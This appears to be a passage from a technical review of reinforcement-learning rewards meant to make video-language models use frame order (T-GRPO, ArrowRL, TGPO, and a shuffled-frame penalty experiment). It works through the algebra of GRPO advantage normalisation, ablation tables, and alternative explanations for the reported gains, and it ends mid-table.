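This kind of judge can show that the model writes more about the order of events after T-GRPO, since a gap of 15 points is unlikely to come from the judge's occasional mistakes if those affect both models alike. But the model may not have used the order of the frames to reach its answer. It can recognise the fried eggs in one late frame, choose its option, and describe opening the fridge and cracking the eggs because meals are usually made that way. A useful control would be to show Video-R1 shuffled frames and score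 the responses with the same judge. If about three quarters of them were still classed as temporal reasoning, the descriptions of order would mostly reflect the model's writing style rather than the order of the frames.

### A bonus for departing from the reversed video's answer

Shuffling a video's frames removes the evidence about their order, while reversing them often introduces evidence for a different answer. On TVBench, a benchmark designed to require temporal understanding, Xue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.7% on forward videos, 42.3% on shuffled ones and 33.7% on reversed ones, which is about chance. Their reward, ArrowRL, uses the sharper contrast between forward and reversed videos.

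The model writes eight rollouts $o_i$ on the original video and a single response $\tilde o$ on the reversed one, always choosing the most likely next token for the latter. With $o^{*}$ as the reference answer, a rollout earns

$$r_i=\operatorname{Sim}(o_i,o^{*})+\alpha_i\,\bigl[1-\operatorname{Sim}(o_i,\tilde o)\bigr]$$

where Sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. The first term rewards agreement with the reference, and the second, the reverse reward, favours responses unlike the one to the reversed video. The weight $\alpha_i$ is normally 0.5. It drops to zero when $\operatorname{Sim}(\tilde o,o^{*})$ is above 0.5, because a reversed video that still leads to the right answer suggests that direction does not matter for that question. This switch is how ArrowRL spares static questions.

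For multiple choice, similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they do not. Suppose a clip shows a door closing, the options are "closing", "opening" and "staying still", and the model answers "opening" to the reversed clip. A rollout that says "closing" then gets a reward of 1.5, "staying still" gets 0.5 and "opening" gets 0. If four of eight rollouts say "closing" and two choose each wrong option, their advantages are +0.96 for "closing", −0.58 for "staying still" and −1.35 for "opening", where an answer-only reward would give +1, −1 and −1. The term mainly increases the penalty for the wrong answer that matches the reversed clip and reduces it for the other wrong answer. With only two options, this shift does not occur, because every wrong rollout matches the reversed answer and every correct one gets 1.5 instead of 1.

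Under exact matching, a correct rollout never loses the bonus while the term is active, because its answer could match $\tilde o$ only if $\tilde o$ were also correct, and the switch would then turn the term off. Suppose a model says "opening" about every door. On a clip of a door opening, it gives the same correct answer to both versions, so the switch turns the term off, as it would for a static question, and the model earns full reward. On a clip of a door closing, the answer is wrong and the ordinary reward already discourages it. Rahman's tests suggest that the term would miss many such cases, since most of the models' errors on reversed clips were the correct answers for the forward versions.

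The published ArrowRL models did not depend on this version of the reward. In their only multiple-choice training task, the model watched an action played forwards and backwards, separated by two seconds of black screen, and had to identify the reversed segment. Such a video is the same when reversed, so there is no difference between the two directions to reward. Xue and colleagues say that they did not apply the reverse reward directly to this task. The reward was applied only to open-ended answers and captions.

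The language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rates how similar two texts are, so the bonus can differ between good responses. In one of the paper's examples, a hand puts cheese on a board, and the video model describes the reversed video as someone picking cheese up. A caption saying the hands are "arranging" cheese gets a reverse reward of 0.6, while one saying a hand is "placing" it gets 0.8. After weighting, the more precise caption has a 0.1 advantage.

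That caption also mentions bread and berries on the table, which the description of the reversed video left out. Extra detail makes two texts less similar even when it has nothing to do with direction, so a model might earn part of this bonus by writing fuller captions. The term for agreement with the reference limits this only to the extent that the reference is also sparing with detail. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a language-model judge can bias the reward, though they found its scores consistent and reasonable.

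### Which of ArrowRL's gains come from the reversal

Xue and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion parameters for 2,000 steps each. They used 1,100 videos for the direction task, 11,800 open questions selected for sensitivity to playback direction, and 11,700 videos with separate human captions for the forward and reversed versions.

They also built a benchmark, AoTBench ("AoT" stands for arrow of time), with three parts. In the first, the model identifies which of two segments is playing backwards. In the second, it matches videos with captions, choosing either a segment for a caption or a caption for a video. The third contains 1,800 questions from existing benchmarks for which reversing the video strongly changed the option probabilities of three test models. The table shows accuracy on these parts and on three existing benchmarks, before and after ArrowRL training, with Video-R1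 for comparison. The last row is Vinoground's group score, which counts a pair of videos and captions only if the model matches them correctly in both directions.

| Accuracy (%), before → after ArrowRL | LLaVA-OV-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video-R1-7B (no ArrowRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, ReverseFilm | 50.0 → 54.2 | 50.0 → 69.1 | 50.0 → 51.4 | 50.0 |
| Direction, UCF101 | 51.6 → 57.4 | 51.6 → 72.6 | 51.6 → 54.8 | 51.6 |
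| Choose segment | 56.3 → 57.9 | 56.3 → 57.1 | 53.4 → 55.6 | 56.3 |
| Choose caption | 62.4 → 66.1 | 62.3 → 68.8 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 62.5 |
| Order-sensitive questions | 46.2 → 53.2 | 44.3 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 58.8 | 46.7 |
| TempCompass | 69.6 → 70.7 | 72.3 → 74.8 | 73.8 → 75.5 | 73.1 |
| TVBench | 48.9 → 49.9 | 48.6 → 51.5 | 54.7 → 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Vinoground, group | 14.8 → 17.6 | 14.4 → 20.0 | 16.4 → 27.2 | 11.8 |

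The identical scores of 50.0 and 51.6 in the direction rows come from models that gave the same answer whatever the video showed. Video-R1, one of these models, also scored below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from, in every other row except segment choice. The order bonus may not have caused these lower scores, because Video-R1 also went through an earlier supervised stage that lowered its TempCompass score. Still, the results show that a model can be trained with a reward that compares ordered and shuffled frames and remain unable to tell which of two clips is running backwards.

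ArrowRL improved every score in the table, most of all for Qwen2-VL on direction in UCF101, where accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.6%. But the model's training had included the same task on other UCF101 videos, without the reverse reward. To isolate the reverse reward's effect, Xue and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL with the reward removed ($\alpha=0$) and, separately, with the switch disabled, so that the reward also applied to static questions.

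| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy (%) | Direction, ReverseFilm | Direction, UCF101 | Choose segment | Choose caption | Order-sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.0 | 51.6 | 53.4 | 66.6 | 49.6 |
| ArrowRL without the reverse reward | 51.4 | 59.2 | 49.8 | 63.7 | 52.3 |
| ArrowRL without the switch | 54.9 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 | 55.4 |
| Full ArrowRL | 51.4 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 58.8 |

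Adding the reverse reward raised scores in the last three columns, which cover caption matching and questions from other benchmarks, by 5.8, 5.9 and 6.5 points. It did not change the direction score on ReverseFilm, and it lowered the UCF101 score by 4.4 points. The size and consistency of the gains make this better evidence than the Video-R1 ablation. The gains on order-sensitive questions are the strongest evidence, because the captioned videos in training and testing come from the same dataset.

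Part of Qwen2.5-VL's gain over its untrained score may come from how Xue and colleagues selected the questions. They discarded questions that all three of their test models, including Qwen2.5-VL, answered correctly, so chance lowered its untrained score somewhat, and any retraining might have raised it. This selection cannot explain the 6.5-point difference between the two trained versions, which answered the same questions. Qwen2-VL was not used in the selection and still gained 6.8 points.

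The overall averages are less reliable than the scores for individual tasks because they depend on how the tasks are weighted. Xue and colleagues report 56.2% for the untrained model, 55.6% without the reverse reward, 58.3% without the switch and 60.7% for the full method, and conclude that removing the reverse reward leaves the model worse than it started. These figures match an average weighted by the number of questions in each task. If the five tasks count equally, the model trained without the reverse reward scores higher than the untrained model (55.3% against 54.2%), and the switch makes almost no difference (57.9% without it, 58.0% with it).

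Scores on TempCompass and TVBench rose by 1.0 to 2.9 points, and the Vinoground group score rose by 2.8 to 10.8 points. No ablation on the existing benchmarks separates the effect of the reverse reward from that of training on videos chosen for their temporal direction, so the gains could be due as much to the videos as to the reward.

### Subtracting the score on shuffled frames

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models*, return to shuffling but replace the bonus with a subtraction. Their method, Temporal Global Policy Optimization (TGPO), is for video from a camera that a person wears. The model writes eight rollouts *y* on the ordered frames and one response $\hat y$ on shuffled frames, taking the most likely token each time. Each rollout's reward becomes

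$$r_T(y)=r(y)-r(\hat y)$$

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for correct format. If the model can answer from shuffled frames, a correct rollout scores zero and a wrong one −1. If it cannot, a correct rollout scores 1 and a wrong one zero.

The subtracted number is the same for all eight rollouts, so ordinary GRPO would remove it again when it subtracts the group's mean. TGPO therefore takes the mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$ over all the rollouts in a mini-batch *B* of different questions. In its GRPO version, training maximises the expected value of

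$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_{j,i}|}\sum_{t}w_{j,i,t}\,\frac{r_T(y_{j,i})-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *j* indexes questions, *i* the |*G*| = 8 rollouts and *t* tokens. The weight *w* is GRPO's probability ratio, and the last term is the usual penalty on drift, with β = 0.0001. A second version follows GSPO, a related method that replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean over the whole response.

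Comparing across questions changes how static questions are treated. Suppose a batch has two questions, leaving format aside. The first asks which way a car moves. Four of eight rollouts are right, and the response to shuffled frames is wrong. The second asks what colour the car is, and every response is right, whether or not the frames are shuffled.

| Rollout | $r_T$ | Advantage under TGPO | Advantage under GRPO |
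|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, correct | 1 | +1.73 | +1 |
| Direction, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Colour, correct | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |

Training would discourage the correct colour as strongly as the wrong direction. Xu and colleagues expect small or negative advantages on questions that do not need order, and they describe this as reducing the influence of such questions. But a negative advantage actively discourages a correct answer. Whether the correct colour gets one depends on the rest of the batch. Wrong answers to questions that the model can answer from shuffled frames score −1 and lower the batch mean, and with enough of them the correct colour would have a positive advantage again.

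The response to shuffled frames can also be right by luck. On a four-option question that depends on order, a model with no other clue guesses correctly a quarter of the time. When it does, TGPO treats the question as one that does not need order. T-GRPO's four rollouts on shuffled frames give a somewhat steadier estimate.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, with 32 frames per video and no supervised stage. They used the same data and settings for the plain algorithms.

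| Accuracy (%) | Untrained, with written reasoning | GRPO | TGPO, GRPO version | GSPO | TGPO, GSPO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.4 | 46.5 | 49.6 | 45.4 | 49.7 |
| EgoPlan | 22.2 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 36.3 | 36.7 |
| EgoPlan 2 | 23.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 | 32.7 | 41.1 |
| VLM4D | 37.1 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| EgoTempo | 31.6 | 40.0 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 42.6 |

TGPO outperforms the plain algorithms in all ten comparisons, by about 3 points on average. It differs from them in two ways, the shuffled comparison and the batch-wide normalisation, and no ablation tests these separately. The normalisation could help by itself. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on text models, REINFORCE++, in which averaging rewards over a batch made training more robust.

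The results on EgoPlan 2 suggest that stability explains part of TGPO's advantage. Test reward fell during training for GRPO, GSPO and the GSPO version of TGPO. Summed over the first 3,000 steps, it was almost the same for GRPO (784) as for TGPO's GRPO version (787), and slightly higher for GSPO (552) than for TGPO's GSPO version (545). Yet TGPO's reported accuracies are 5.2 and 8.4 points higher. Gaps that large without a matching lead during training suggest that the result depends heavily on which checkpoint is tested. Two missing experiments would help to separate the explanations: training GRPO with batch-wide normalisation and no shuffled response, and testing the trained models on shuffled frames.

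### Different shortcuts, different costs

Other systems have since adopted the comparison with shuffled frames. *Reasoning as Intersection* (2026) uses T-GRPO's condition, including its treatment of ties, as one of four parts of its reward. The other three cover correctness, the format of the response, and agreement with a set of frames likely to contain the evidence.

*Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) trains models to find when an event starts and ends. It shuffles only the frames in a short window around each of those two moments, then measures how much less probable the model's own reasoning becomes, without generating new answers. It rewards reasoning whose probability drops, subject to a condition on how well the predicted interval overlaps the true one. Each rollout gets its own score, but the training videos must have known start and end times.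 A drop in probability also shows only that the wording depends on those frames, so the reasoning may not have produced the answer.

These rewards define a shortcut differently. T-GRPO and TGPO check whether the model succeeds without ordered frames, while ArrowRL checks whether it gives the same response when the frame order changes.

| | What it treats as a shortcut | Static questions | Extra responses for every eight rollouts |
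|---|---|---|---|
| T-GRPO | Lower accuracy on ordered frames than on shuffled ones | No separate treatment; ties earn the bonus | 4 |
| ArrowRL | A response similar to the one for the reversed video | Term off if the reversed video still leads to the reference answer | 1 |
| TGPO | A reward no higher than that of the shuffled response | No separate treatment; correct answers may lose probability | 1 |
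| Shuffling near the event | Reasoning that stays as probable when nearby frames are shuffled | Do not arise, since every question asks for times | None, but the model must re-score each rollout |

The three methods reward a model differently when it answers correctly from a single frame. Under T-GRPO, the model scores the same on ordered and shuffled frames, and it usually gets the bonus if it is right every time. Under ArrowRL, it triggers the switch and keeps its ordinary reward. Only TGPO removes the credit for such an answer, but it treats the frying-pan shortcut and a legitimate answer about the colour of a car alike, because both stay correct when the frames are shuffled.

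The extra responses to shuffled or reversed frames increase the total generated by 50% in T-GRPO and by 12.5% in ArrowRL and TGPO. The model isn't trained on these responses, so updating it takes no more compute. For open answers, ArrowRL also uses a 70-billion-parameter judge that makes 17 comparisons per question: eight with the reference, eight with the reversed-video response and one for the switch. A reward for agreement with the reference alone would need only the first eight.

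## When the extra reward changes training and when it cancels out

A reward affects training only through the advantages computed from it. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a bonus matters only if it changes how the rollouts in a group compare with one another. Du and colleagues argue that T-GRPO's bonus for doing at least as well on ordered frames as on shuffled ones often doesn't change that comparison. Their argument is algebraic, so it holds for any model and any videos as long as its assumptions do.

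### Why a shared bonus disappears

Let $c_i$ be 1 if rollout *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, with group mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. If every correct rollout gets the same bonus *C*, the reward is $(1+C)c_i$. The mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, so the advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{(1+C)(c_i-\bar c)}{(1+C)\sigma_c+\epsilon}\approx\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

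where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The right-hand side is the advantage without any bonus.

Du and colleagues give only the algebra. The numerical examples here and below are original calculations from the published formulas, not results from training runs. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct. With rewards of 1 for correct rollouts and 0 for incorrect ones, the advantages are +1 and −1. T-GRPO's bonus of 0.3 raises the reward for correct rollouts to 1.3. The mean and standard deviation are then both 0.65, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. A bonus of 3 would give the same advantages.

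A bonus given to every rollout, right or wrong, would vanish even earlier, when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove this for rewards shared by a whole group in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Feng and colleagues restrict the bonus to correct rollouts because they expect that giving it to every rollout would dilute the signal. The restricted bonus survives the subtraction, but dividing by the standard deviation then removes it. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on models that zoom into large images, states the general rule that GRPO's advantages stay the same if all the rewards in a group are multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same constant. The multiplier must be positive, so a penalty on correct answers that makes 1 + *C* negative would reverse the signal.

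The update that remains has a simple form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards, leaving aside clipping and the penalty on drift, a question contributes

$$g=\sigma_c\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that makes the correct rollouts more probable and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. T-GRPO's bonus changes neither the direction nor the length of this update. In particular, a correct rollout that followed the cooking from the fridge onwards and one that spotted the frying pan count equally in $\bar s_+$, because both get the same bonus.

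### When part of the bonus survives

The cancellation is exact, apart from ε, only if the rest of the reward also takes only two values in the group, one for correct rollouts and one for wrong ones. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) derives the same condition for a different bonus on correct answers, and notes that the condition can fail when rewards are graded or when format rewards vary between responses.

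Video-R1 breaks the tie with a length bonus, which adds 0.2 to the reward of each correct rollout whose length falls within a set range. The table shows what the order bonus changes in four invented groups of eight rollouts. The third group assumes a format reward of one point.

| Group of eight rollouts | Advantages without the order bonus | Advantages with it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 4 wrong | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.00, −1.00 |
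| 2 correct within the length range, 2 correct outside it, 4 wrong | +1.17, +0.81, −0.99 | +1.14, +0.85, −0.99 |
| 4 correct, 3 wrong in the right format, 1 wrong in the wrong format | +0.90, −0.54, −1.98 | +0.93, −0.63, −1.83 |
| 8 correct, 7 of them within the length range | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.38, −2.65 |

The changes are small and unrelated to frame order. In the second group, the order bonus makes length count for less because the same 0.2 is now divided by a larger standard deviation. In the third group, it makes correctness count for more relative to format.

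The bonus has a larger effect when answers are graded on a scale. For free-form questions, Feng and colleagues suggest counting an answer as correct if its score is above a threshold such as 0.5. Suppose four rollouts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The bonus raises the advantage of the second rollout from +0.29 to +0.57 and lowers that of the third from −0.48 to −0.69. This makes the graded reward behave more like a right-or-wrong one, again regardless of which rollouts used the order of the frames.

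If all eight rollouts are correct and nothing else in the reward varies, every advantage is zero with or without the order bonus. Such groups are common on easy questions, since a model that is right 90% of the time gets all eight right on 43% of attempts. In the last row of the table, the length bonus does vary, and the one rollout outside the range has an advantage of −2.65, which is worse than the −1 for a wrong answer in an evenly split group. *ViRA* proves that this value does not depend on the size of the bonus, so a length bonus of 0.002 would have the same effect. The order bonus still has no effect because it raises all eight rewards equally.

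### Algorithms that keep the bonus

Bay and Yearick also analyse Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A question then contributes $(1+C)\,\sigma_c^2\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$, so the order bonus makes the step 30% longer but doesn't change its direction. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a different way of rescaling right-or-wrong rewards, which cancels under GRPO but not when only the mean is subtracted.

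Other algorithms keep the division but apply it differently. *ViRA* uses one scale for a whole batch of questions, which preserves a bonus that some questions earn and others do not. CRPO, Du and colleagues' own method, uses one scale for both the original and the altered video. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each kind of reward separately before adding them. The order bonus is 0.3 for correct rollouts and 0 for wrong ones, which normalises to +1 and −1, the same values as correctness. The sums are +2 and −2, so the bonus doubles the advantages whatever its original size, unless the developer reweights the normalised terms.

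| Four of eight correct | No order bonus | Order bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±1 | ±1 |
| Dr. GRPO | ±0.5 | ±0.65 |
| One scale for a batch containing one question of each kind | ±0.86 | ±1.12 |
| Each reward normalised separately | ±1 | ±2 |

Where the bonus survives, its usefulness depends on which questions earn it. For a model that ignores order and is right half the time, the 58% chance of meeting T-GRPO's condition comes from

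$$\Pr(p\ge\tilde p)=\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{8}{k}\frac{1}{2^{8}}\sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}\binom{4}{j}\frac{1}{2^{4}}=\frac{2371}{4096}\approx 58\%$$

where *k* and *j* are the numbers of correct rollouts among the eight on ordered frames and the four on shuffled ones. The chance was 86% for a model whose accuracy falls from a half to a quarter when the frames are shuffled.

Under Dr. GRPO, the bonus would therefore lengthen the average step by about 17% on questions where the model ignores order and by about 26% on questions where it uses order, so the second kind gets only about 7% more weight. Du and colleagues generated eight shuffled rollouts instead of four when they reimplemented T-GRPO. This changes the two probabilities to 60% and 91%, which hardly improves the test's ability to separate the two kinds of question.

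Removing the division also has a much larger effect on the weighting of hard and easy questions than on the weighting of questions that depend on order. Under GRPO, a question with one correct rollout in eight produces a step 66% as long as an evenly split question does, other things being equal. Under Dr. GRPO, the figure is 44%. A developer who switched to Dr. GRPO to keep the order bonus from cancelling out would need to compare the results with Dr. GRPO without the bonus to see what the bonus contributed.

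Gao and colleagues identify another distortion, which occurs even without the division. T-GRPO's bonus depends on how many rollouts in the group are correct, so each correct rollout makes the others more likely to earn it. This raises the group mean, and subtracting that mean lowers the correct rollout's own advantage. With eight rollouts and a model that is right half the time, this removes only about 2% of the advantage of being correct, but the effect would be larger in smaller groups.

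### Partial credit in ArrowRL

When ArrowRL applies its reverse reward, with weight α, to a multiple-choice question, a correct rollout earns 1 + α. A wrong rollout earns α if its answer differs from the reversed-video answer and 0 if it matches.

With two options, every wrong rollout matches the reversed-video answer, so correct rollouts earn 1 + α, wrong ones earn 0, and the bonus cancels exactly as in T-GRPO. With more options, the bonus still cancels if all the wrong rollouts match the reversed-video answer. It also cancels if none of them does, because every rollout then earns α, which is removed when the mean is subtracted. ArrowRL therefore differs from GRPO on a multiple-choice question only if some wrong rollouts match the reversed-video answer and others don't.

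Du and colleagues set α to 0.25 in their reimplementation, half of Xue and colleagues' value, so the possible rewards are 1.25, 0.25 and 0. In the earlier example of a closing door, where the model answers "opening" to the reversed clip, the advantages become +0.99 for "closing", −0.77 for "staying still" and −1.21 for "opening". The advantages of the two wrong answers are closer together than with Xue and colleagues' value, but "opening" is still penalised more.

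The effect is much stronger if all eight rollouts are wrong. Under GRPO alone, such a group does not contribute to training. Under ArrowRL, if four rollouts say "staying still" and four say "opening", the rewards are 0.25 and 0 and the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then reinforces "staying still" as strongly as it would reinforce the right answer in an evenly split group. If only one rollout says "staying still", its advantage is +2.65. Lowering α does not help, because α cancels when the rewards are normalised. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes the same effect in a different training method, where a small extra term can produce full-size advantages in groups whose answers would otherwise all earn the same reward.

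The effect should be most common on hard questions, where all eight rollouts in a group are more likely to be wrong. This happens in 10% of groups if the model is right a quarter of the time, and in 43% if it is right a tenth of the time. The effect might sometimes be useful. If a model says "opening" whichever way the door moves, reinforcing any other answer weakens that habit and may make "closing" more likely to appear in a later group. But the video supports "staying still" no better than "opening", and nothing in an all-wrong group favours the right answer.

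Little of this applies to the models that Xue and colleagues published, because about 95% of their training examples were open-ended questions and captions. For these, a language model scores each response separately, so the bonus varies between good responses and the division does not cancel it. The division can also magnify the bonus. If eight captions agree equally well with the reference, and four score 0.6 on the reverse reward and four score 0.8, their advantages are −1 and +1 whatever the value of α. A consistent preference for captions that describe the direction of motion would then fully affect training, but so would an arbitrary difference in the judge's scores. The cancellation argument is therefore compatible with Xue and colleagues' ablation, in which the average score was higher with the reverse reward. Du and colleagues say that the argument does not cover every reward based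 on altered videos.

### Why T-GRPO might still score higher

If the argument is right, T-GRPO should train a model almost exactly as GRPO does when answers are scored only as right or wrong. But T-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in Feng and colleagues' ablation and on most of the benchmarks in Du and colleagues' own comparison.

Chance is one possible reason, because two training runs with the same advantage formula sample different rollouts, learn from them and so diverge. Neither paper reports repeated runs of this comparison, so the size of that variation is unknown.

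The part of the bonus that does not cancel out may also help for reasons unrelated to frame order. In Du and colleagues' runs, it could do so only through the format reward, since their accuracy reward is right-or-wrong and they list no length bonus. Giving correctness more weight relative to format might help while the model is still learning the format. In Video-R1, the order bonus also weakens the length bonus, but this is unlikely to have helped, because average accuracy fell when Feng and colleagues removed the length bonus. The code behind either set of runs may also differ from the published equations, for example in how it groups rollouts before normalising.

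The training curves do not establish whether the bonus changes training or cancels out. Du and colleagues report that the bonuses of T-GRPO and ArrowRL stayed low and fairly flat, which they consider consistent with cancellation, while Feng and colleagues report a steady rise. But T-GRPO's average bonus tends to follow accuracy whether or not the bonus influences training. In Du and colleagues' runs, accuracy reached about 70% within the first fifth of training, which left less room for a later rise.

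A direct test would be to train the same model with each of the four combinations of using or omitting the order bonus and the division, repeating each with several random seeds. If the cancellation argument is right, the bonus should make a difference only without the division. A fifth version, without the division, could give the bonus to correct rollouts on randomly chosen questions, as often as T-GRPO does. If it improved as much as the version with the real bonus, the improvement would come from larger update steps rather than from the comparison with shuffled frames.

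## Penalising correct answers that do not change: an experiment on strength and timing

Video-R1 varied the size of its order bonus and found that average accuracy hardly changed, but it did not measure whether a larger bonus made the model depend more on frame order. In June 2026, Xu measured this for a different reward, which penalises correct answers that stay the same after the frames are shuffled. Xu trained one model with several penalty strengths and also varied when in training the penalty began.

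### The reward and the runs

Each response earns

$$R=0.9\,c+0.1\,f-\lambda\,c\,u$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer, *f* is 1 for the required format, and *u* is 1 if the model gives the same answer to the shuffled video. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the last term contains *c*, only correct answers can incur it. In the cooking example, a model that answers "she fries eggs" to both the ordered and the shuffled clip loses λ. A model that answers "she washes the dishes" to both misses the 0.9 for correctness but pays no penalty.

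Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a GRPO-style algorithm and froze the vision encoder, so training could change only how the rest of the model used the encoder's output.

| Run | λ | Starting point | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 0 | Untrained model | 500 |
| Second random seed | 0 | Untrained model | 80 |
| Intermediate penalty | 1 | Untrained model | 150 |
| Strong penalty | 2 | Untrained model | 150 |
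| Timing runs | 1 | Main run before, at or after the rise in unchanged answers | 50 each |

To track the effect, Xu tested saved checkpoints on 640 five-option questions about the order or progression of actions and events. The questions were built from NExT-QA and held out from training. The model answered each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled, always choosing the most likely next token. Xu recorded the unchanged-answer rate, the accuracy on ordered frames, and the share of answers that were both correct and unchanged.

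### A sudden rise, and a fall with stronger penalties

Without a penalty, the unchanged-answer rate started at about 0.75 to 0.78 and climbed to 0.91, with the jump at around steps 16 to 24. The second seed showed the same early rise. With λ = 1 the rate first rose and then came back down, and Xu describes this as a shortcut that forms and then reverses. The rates eventually levelled off at very different heights:

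| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged-answer rate | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on ordered frames | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

With 640 questions, the standard error of each figure is no more than 2 points, so the choice of questions can't explain differences this large. Variation between training runs is harder to judge, because Xu did only one run at each penalty strength and repeated only the start of the run without a penalty. Still, the penalty very probably changed the model's behaviour, because a reward that cancelled out would be unlikely to move the unchanged-answer rate by 43 points.

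Xu reads the early rise at λ = 0 as the abrupt appearance of a shortcut, but there are other possible explanations. A model that becomes more confident also changes fewer of its answers when its input changes in any way, relevant or not. Learning the answer format could have a similar effect if a response that the marking program cannot read counts as a changed answer. Excluding unreadable answers reversed a result in Sadhu and Cooper's tests on NExT-QA. A model trained with GRPO scored 7.9 points below one trained by supervised learning, but 0.75 points above it when they compared only questions with readable answers.

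Testing a second alteration that should not change the answers, such as slightly brighter frames, would help to separate these explanations. If the answers became stable under brightening at the same training steps as under shuffling, the rise would mostly reflect a model whose answers had become more stable in general. If they became stable only under shuffling, Xu's interpretation would be much stronger.

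Xu also compared the model's internal activations across the three penalty strengths. The differences in the middle layers were within the variation expected from resampling the data, and Xu presents them only as exploratory.

### Where the lost accuracy went

The strong penalty lowered accuracy by 27 points. In Xu's interpretation, those points had come from the shortcut rather than from use of the video. Xu's three measurements are enough to check this because together they determine the share of questions in each of four categories. The first row below is Xu's, and the others follow by subtraction.

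| Share of questions (%) | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unchanged after shuffling | 78 | 47 | 38 |
| Correct, changed after shuffling | 4 | 14 | 17 |
| Wrong, unchanged after shuffling | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong, changed after shuffling | 5 | 19 | 35 |

If the penalty had taught the model to follow events, answers should have moved from the first row (correct and unchanged) to the second (correct and changed). The model would still have been right about the eggs, but it would have relied on what happened after the fridge opened. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, correct unchanged answers did fall by 40 points, but correct changed answers rose by only 13. Answers that changed and were wrong on the original video rose the most, from 5% to 35%. They account for 30 of the 43 points by which the unchanged-answer rate fell.

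Even the 13-point rise is weak evidence of better video use, because random answering would produce it too. Suppose we replace about 44% of the unpenalised model's answers, in both conditions, with randomly chosen options. Its accuracy drops to 55%, the same as under the strong penalty. The unchanged-answer rate drops to about 43%, and correct answers that change rise to about 21%, more than the 17% Xu's model reached. The same calculation at λ = 1 gives about 19%, where Xu found 14%. The increase in correct changed answers is therefore no larger than a model could get by becoming less reliable, though this doesn't mean that the trained model answers at random.

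Xu is right that some of the accuracy at λ = 0 may have come from guessing. *Lost in Time* (2024) reports that Tarsier-34B scored 47.6% on all of NExT-QA from text alone, where chance is 20%. But a model that had learned to use the video would also give the answers that were guessed correctly, so removing the guesses should lower accuracy only on questions that the model cannot answer from the video.

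The penalised models may also have ended up worse than the untrained one. Sadhu and Cooper tested the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B on 300 temporal questions from NExT-QA, and it scored 70.7%, well above the penalised models' 61% and 55%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets contain different questions and the untrained model may have guessed too. Still, it makes it harder to explain the lower scores as a return to the accuracy the model had without guessing.

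### When a wrong answer earns more

The lost accuracy may have a simpler explanation in the reward itself. A well-formatted correct answer earns 1 if it changes after shuffling and 1 − λ if it does not. A well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.1 either way. A correct answer that does not change therefore earns less than a wrong one when λ is above 0.9.

| Response to the original video | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 (not tested) | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
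|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, changed after shuffling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, unchanged after shuffling | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, right format | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both of Xu's penalties are above the threshold, so no run tested a penalty that merely made a correct unchanged answer less valuable. In the text and code experiments of *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 for detected cheating allowed the true reward to recover and keep improving.

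The strength of this incentive depends on whether the program compares all rollouts for a question with one shared answer to the shuffled video or pairs each rollout with a separate answer to that video. Xu does not specify which in the appendix on reproducing the experiment. The table shows GRPO advantages for a group with four correct and four wrong rollouts, all in the right format. In the paired case, two of the four correct answers happen to match the shuffled-video answers they are paired with.

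| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared shuffled answer, correct** | | | |
| Correct rollouts | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong rollouts | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Shared shuffled answer, wrong** | | | |
| Correct rollouts | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong rollouts | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Separate shuffled answers** | | | |
| Correct, changed | +1 | +1.72 | +1.34 |
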